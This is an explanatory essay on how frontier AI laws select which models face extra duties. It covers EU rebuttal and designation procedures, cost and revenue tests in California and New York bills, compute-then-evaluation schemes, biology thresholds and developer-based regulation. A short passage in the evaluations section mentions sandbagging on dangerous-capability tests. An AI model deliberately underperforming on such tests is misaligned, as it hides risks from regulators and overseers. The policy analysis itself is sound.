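The EU AI Act uses other evidence alongside compute, both to exempt models above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP and to cover models below it. Article 52(2) lets a provider avoid the extra duties for a model above the threshold by successfully arguing that it poses no systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission apply those duties to a model below the threshold by designating it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

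#### Getting a model out

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and can include arguments for exempting the model from the duties that follow. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, whose evidence should include the model's benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the arguments, but the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

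The main way to rebut the classification is to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Safeguards don't count, so a provider can't exempt a highly capable model by showing that it refuses dangerous requests. The law firm DLA Piper warns that rebuttal can be difficult because a provider may have to show that various capabilities have not emerged and will not emerge. It adds that the Commission has broad discretion to decide which models count as the most advanced.

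Rebuttal is a good way to find false positives because the provider of a harmless model has a reason to come forward. It suits a law aimed at the frontier, since many models above the EU threshold are far smaller than the largest. But the Commission says the level of capability it compares models with will change over time. If the aim is to cover a fixed dangerous capability, this is the wrong comparison because it can exempt a model that still has that capability.

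The procedure is also less useful for models that were at the frontier when their providers notified the Commission but fell behind later. The Commission considers whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so a provider has its strongest case when its model is already behind the frontier as it crosses the compute threshold.

#### Bringing a model in

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. Heim and Koessler note that the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can therefore designate a model that is risky because many people rely on it, even if it took little compute to train.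 The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Nobody has a reason to volunteer a dangerous model for designation, so the Commission has to find it. Suppose it could test only 16 of the 160 models below the threshold in the invented example. If it chose them at random, it would catch an average of 0.18 of the 2 dangerous models. If a tip led it to a group of 16 that contained one of them, it would catch an average of 0.9. The power to designate is much more useful if the Commission has good sources of information about small models, such as researchers who test them after release.

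The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains both procedures but gives no example of a model that has gone through either, so providers have little idea how much evidence the Commission will want.

### Conditions about money

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that an amendment added the cost condition because critics expected the bill to cover many models beyond the frontier as compute prices fell.

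A cost condition acts like a compute threshold that rises as chips get cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, the same amount would buy 2.4 × 10^26 in 2026 and 4.1 × 10^26 in 2028. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been above a $100 million limit in 2024 but would be below it in 2026, even though cheaper chips do not make the model safer.

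California's SB 53 uses the developer's revenue as a test instead of the training cost. Its sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opposition, raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and dropping models below the compute threshold (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Only developers above the revenue limit have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have only the reporting duties.

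New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. The amended law uses California's revenue test instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt.

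The table applies these conditions to four invented developers, with training costs at 2026 prices.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Training run | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 operations, $124 million | Covered | All duties |
| $20 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations, $83 million | Exempt | All duties |
| $50 million | 3 × 10^26 operations, $124 million | Covered | Lighter duties only |
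| $50 million | 5 × 10^25 operations, $21 million | Exempt | Exempt |

None of these laws covers the small developer in the last row, even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer in the third row has trained a model as large as the first company's but doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It might be a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. New York's original test would have covered such a laboratory because of its spending on computing, but the revenue test that replaced it does not.

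Revenue is also a poor sign of danger. Suppose half the 40 models above the original line come from developers below the revenue limit, and that these models are as likely to be dangerous as the others. Requiring high revenue would cut the false positives from 32 to 16 but raise the false negatives from 2 to 6. Exempting half the models at random would do equally well on average. The capability test removed 80% of the false positives above the line while missing only 10% of the dangerous models.

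The better argument for a revenue condition is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more. That justifies giving them lighter duties or help with compliance, but small companies may also have fewer people to secure and test their models. If so, exempting them could leave out some of the models where the duties would do the most good.

### Compute first, then evaluation

Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select which models get a closer look, and evaluations to determine what their developers must then do. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar sequence for ecological risks. It first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant is above a set level, and assesses the risk more thoroughly only if it is.

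A false positive costs less under this arrangement because the developer of a harmless model can stop after the first stage. Suppose notifying the regulator and testing a model cost $200,000, and the remaining duties cost another $1 million. If all the duties apply to every model above the original line in the invented example, the developers of the 32 harmless ones pay $38.4 million in total. If the remaining duties apply only to models that fail the test, they pay $12.8 million.

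The savings can be used to lower the threshold. If it were lowered to cover 100 models, 90 of them harmless, the developers of the harmless models would pay $18 million for the first stage, and those whose models fail the test, 18 in all, would pay another $18 million. The total of $36 million is slightly less than the original rule cost, and the law would miss one dangerous model instead of two.

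This works only if the test is much cheaper than the duties it can remove. If testing cost $1 million and the remaining duties $200,000, the lower threshold would cost developers of harmless models $93.6 million. The EU's arrangement has this weakness because evaluating the model is one of the main duties. Using cheap screening tests, and fully evaluating only the models that do worryingly well on them, would make a lower threshold more affordable.

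The second stage can impose some duties on a model without imposing all of them. Heim and Koessler suggest that the EU could sort models above the threshold into risk levels and require stronger protections at each higher level. For example, a model with a middling result might need only repeat tests and better security. Such tiers are based more closely on the evidence about each model than California's, which depend on the developer's revenue.

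#### What evaluations miss

Evaluations can more easily show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If testers fail to get a model to write working attack software, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities was only about a year old. Government institutes now run such tests regularly, but a negative result still depends partly on how hard the testers tried.

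Evaluations also come late, and forecasts of capabilities are unreliable. By the time testers find that a model is dangerous, someone may have stolen it or the developer may be using it internally. Security measures therefore need to start when a developer expects to cross the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would let the developer relax them if evaluations show the model is safe enough.

Developers can game the tests too, by sandbagging or by choosing easy ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold solves much of this problem by making the tests compulsory whatever the developer expects to find. But for models below the threshold, the law would still rely on voluntary testing or on outsiders.

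### Leaving room for later improvements

A model that passes its tests may become dangerous when someone trains it further or gives it better tools. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of a safety margin deals with this by setting the line lower from the start. If a model needs C operations of pre-training to be dangerous with today's methods, and later improvements could be worth m times as much compute, the line should be at

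C / m

The estimates from 2023 put m between 5 and 20. If C is 10^26, the threshold would be between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Like any lower threshold, it has the drawback of covering many models that nobody will ever improve in a dangerous way.

The law could instead take account of each model's development after release. Under the EU's guidelines, a model counts as the same one for as long as its provider keeps developing it, and the provider should keep counting the compute. New York's law also counts later fine-tuning towards the compute total, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

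Improvements made by a different company are harder to regulate. The EU generally gives that company a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Both rules can miss large improvements that take little compute. The main phase of reasoning training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 used only about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training, so another company carrying out that phase alone would have stayed below the EU's one-third threshold. DLA Piper has also seen organisations change a model's capabilities substantially with far less than a third of the original compute.

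Evaluators can instead build a margin into the test by fine-tuning the model, giving it good tools, and clearing it only if it still falls well short of the dangerous capability. This costs more per model than a simple test, but it avoids covering hundreds of extra models in case someone improves a few of them.

### Separate lines for biology

Biden's executive order covered models that passed either its general compute threshold or a lower one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reduced under-inclusion among specialised biology models without lowering the threshold for other models. By July 2024, outside researchers had estimated that one model was above the biology threshold.

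The biology threshold was 1,000 times lower than the general one, although specialised tools typically need only about 100 times less compute. The extra margin helped cover unusually efficient tools, but it also meant that many more developers could reach the threshold, since a run of 10^23 operations cost only about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. A university laboratory could afford that, so a duty at this level has to be cheap to comply with.

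Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these models. A threshold is useful only if more compute reliably makes them more dangerous, and there is little research on whether it does. Because data quality matters so much for these models, lowering the threshold could add many harmless ones while still missing a small one trained on carefully chosen data about dangerous viruses. A condition based on the training data might work better than any compute threshold. The regulator would have to define the dangerous data carefully, but it could exclude models unrelated to pathogens.

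The word "mainly" also creates a gap. A developer could train a model on 40% biological sequences and 60% ordinary text and stay under the general threshold, even if the model was as good at designing proteins as a specialised one.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law target large developers instead of large models. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

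Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. A rule based on the developer's spending would have covered it because OpenAI made it. Such a rule would also cover a group of small models that work together, even though none of them is above the threshold.

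Some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law aimed at the company can deal with such failures more naturally. It could require regular reports on new capabilities and security without defining when an updated model becomes a new one.

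They compare AI with finance, where American law often regulates firms according to their size because products change quickly. Medicines change more slowly after approval, so they are easier to regulate one at a time. The comparison with finance is fair for companies that update their models every few weeks, but it fits less well once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can then use the model whatever happens to the company.

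#### Objections and replies

Large companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious. California and New York already count the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

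Under-inclusion is a more serious objection. If smaller developers can make models that help people build biological weapons, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders will miss those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but argue that the largest developers would still need special attention because new dangers are likely to appear in their models first. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their suggestions include investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure. Their proposal therefore suits a law meant to detect new dangers better than one meant to cover every model with a known dangerous capability.

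They also expect a spending limit to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, which is doubtful. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 90-fold since 2023, and the compute used in the largest training runs, at 4.6-fold a year, would have grown about as much in three years. A $1 billion limit would still cover the leading companies, but also more and more companies that spend a small fraction as much.

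Others had already favoured compute. The California expert report of June 2025 warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, preferred compute combined with other measures, at least for now. Both views predate Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, so neither addresses its arguments about small models and company-wide risks.

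*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It acknowledges that laws more often use compute, revenue or spending, but says the choice of measure would make little difference to its audit plan as long as legislators can change the threshold later.

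A law could also combine spending and compute triggers, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. Covering developers that meet either trigger would reduce under-inclusion more than requiring both. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year or has trained a model above 10^26 operations. It would have covered o1-mini because of OpenAI's spending, and it would cover the invented start-up with $50 million in revenue and a run of 3 × 10^26. It would still miss a small developer that made a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, unless the regulator could also designate individual models, as the EU can.
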